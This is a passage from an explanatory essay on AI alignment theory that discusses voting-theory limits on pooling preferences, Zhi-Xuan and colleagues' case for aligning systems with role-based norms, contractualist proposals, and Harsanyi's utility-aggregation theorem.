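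When majority preferences form a cycle, as the patients' do, an option that loses can still change the result. By two to one, the patients prefer the percentage to a hint, a hint to silence, and silence to the percentage. If a rule picks the percentage, the hint has changed the result, because without it silence would have beaten the percentage by two to one. The same is true whichever answer the rule picks.

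Another theorem, by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, shows that when at least three options can win, any voting rule that involves no chance and gives no one complete control will sometimes reward people for misreporting their preferences. Freedman's jurors are programs that cannot lie when they vote, but people could lie in the comparisons used to train them. More accurate reward models would not remove either limit.

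Arrow's theorem is about combining preferences, so it does not prevent a model from predicting each juror's ranking correctly. Freedman's method depends on such predictions, but in tests on real people, models with shared features and personal weights have been only slightly more accurate than pooled models. The method also keeps the shared features fixed while values change, so if people develop a moral concern that is not a combination of those features, no new weights can represent it.

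### Norms for a social role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether AI systems should aim to satisfy preferences at all. They criticise four claims that they think underlie most research on alignment.

| Claim | Objection |
|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a reward function that represents their preferences | They make systematic mistakes, and they construct preferences from values and reasons that may not produce a complete ranking |
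| Rational agents maximise expected reward, and AI systems should too | Rationality does not require this, and the theory does not say which preferences are acceptable |
| A system is aligned with one person if it satisfies that person's preferences | Preferences change over time and conflict between situations |
| A system is aligned with many people if it satisfies their combined preferences | Preferences may not be comparable between people, and no developer has an incentive to build an impartial system |

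They propose aligning each system with standards that suit its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant would not assume it knows what the user wants, would leave hard choices to the user and respect the values behind a request, and might refuse to harm other people. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, gives the example of a hospital, where nurses may focus on caring for the whole patient and doctors on accurate diagnosis. Pooling their preferences could hide this difference.

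Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that reward models in RLHF already approximate a standard instead of anyone's preferences. The people who compare answers usually judge whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, not whether it suits their own taste. On this view, a shared reward function is easier to defend, since people with different tastes can agree on what makes an answer truthful.

An assistant can sometimes follow a norm instead of predicting what a user prefers. If it always asked cancer patients whether they wanted a percentage before giving one, it could serve both groups of Dutch patients without guessing which group a patient belonged to. But it would still have to act on the answer, and it can't ask about every choice it makes in a long reply. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants must learn each user's preferences, and treat this as a separate task from learning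 how to help. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiments.

### Whether norms are easier to learn and agree on

A system also has to learn norms and interpret them. The norm "ask before giving a prognosis", for example, does not specify whether to ask a nurse who wants to know about someone else's tumour. The system could learn how people would apply the norm in her case, but people may disagree about this too, and pooling their judgments has the same problems as pooling their preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that following a limited set of constraints takes less information than inferring a large number of preferences. This is plausible for traffic rules, but a system must know a user's values to respect them.

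Existing research often doesn't specify which standards it uses. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making language models behave in socially desirable ways. Annotators labelled the behaviour each paper aimed for, and the most common label was "underspecified". Many of the papers also didn't define whose judgments they used.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree more easily on a few norms than on how to weigh everyone's preferences, though people may not agree on norms at all. The expectation seems right, since drivers with very different values still stop at red lights. Where a system hardly affects anyone but its user, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would let people use separate systems that serve their own goals. But each of those systems would need information about what its user wants, which brings back the problem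 of modelling individuals.

They also suggest using norms that people would agree to if they negotiated. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) develops a similar idea, in which a system uses low-effort approximations to the ideal agreement and trades off accuracy against effort. But a claim about what people would accept in a negotiation that never takes place is itself a prediction about them, and it is harder to test than a prediction of their choices.

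*Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) objects that negotiation between parties with unacceptable values may produce a real agreement that endorses those values. It argues for non-negotiable minimum standards, though someone would have to choose those too. Li adds that negotiating norms takes time and working institutions, so groups that lack these could end up with systems that serve them less well.

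Russell thinks adding up individual preferences already respects plurality, and he is right that it does not impose one way of life on everybody. If a decision affects only one patient, only her utility can change the sum, so the machine gives her what she prefers.

A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports adding utilities. It assumes that every person and the machine satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, that they all share the same beliefs, and that the machine prefers one option to another whenever everyone does. The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the individual ones:

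U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the assumptions of Harsanyi's theorem, partly because people who find some options incomparable do not have a utility function. Even if the assumptions hold, the theorem does not determine how much weight each person's utility should get. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights, but these mean little without a common unit for different people's utilities.

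The weights matter when people's preferences conflict. In his reply to Gardels, Russell considers a religious belief that requires killing someone. He says the victim's right to life should win every time, which limits how much weight such a belief can have. An unrestricted sum of preferences would favour the killing if enough people held the belief strongly enough. Russell's limit is therefore a norm that people would have to agree on by some means other than adding up their preferences.
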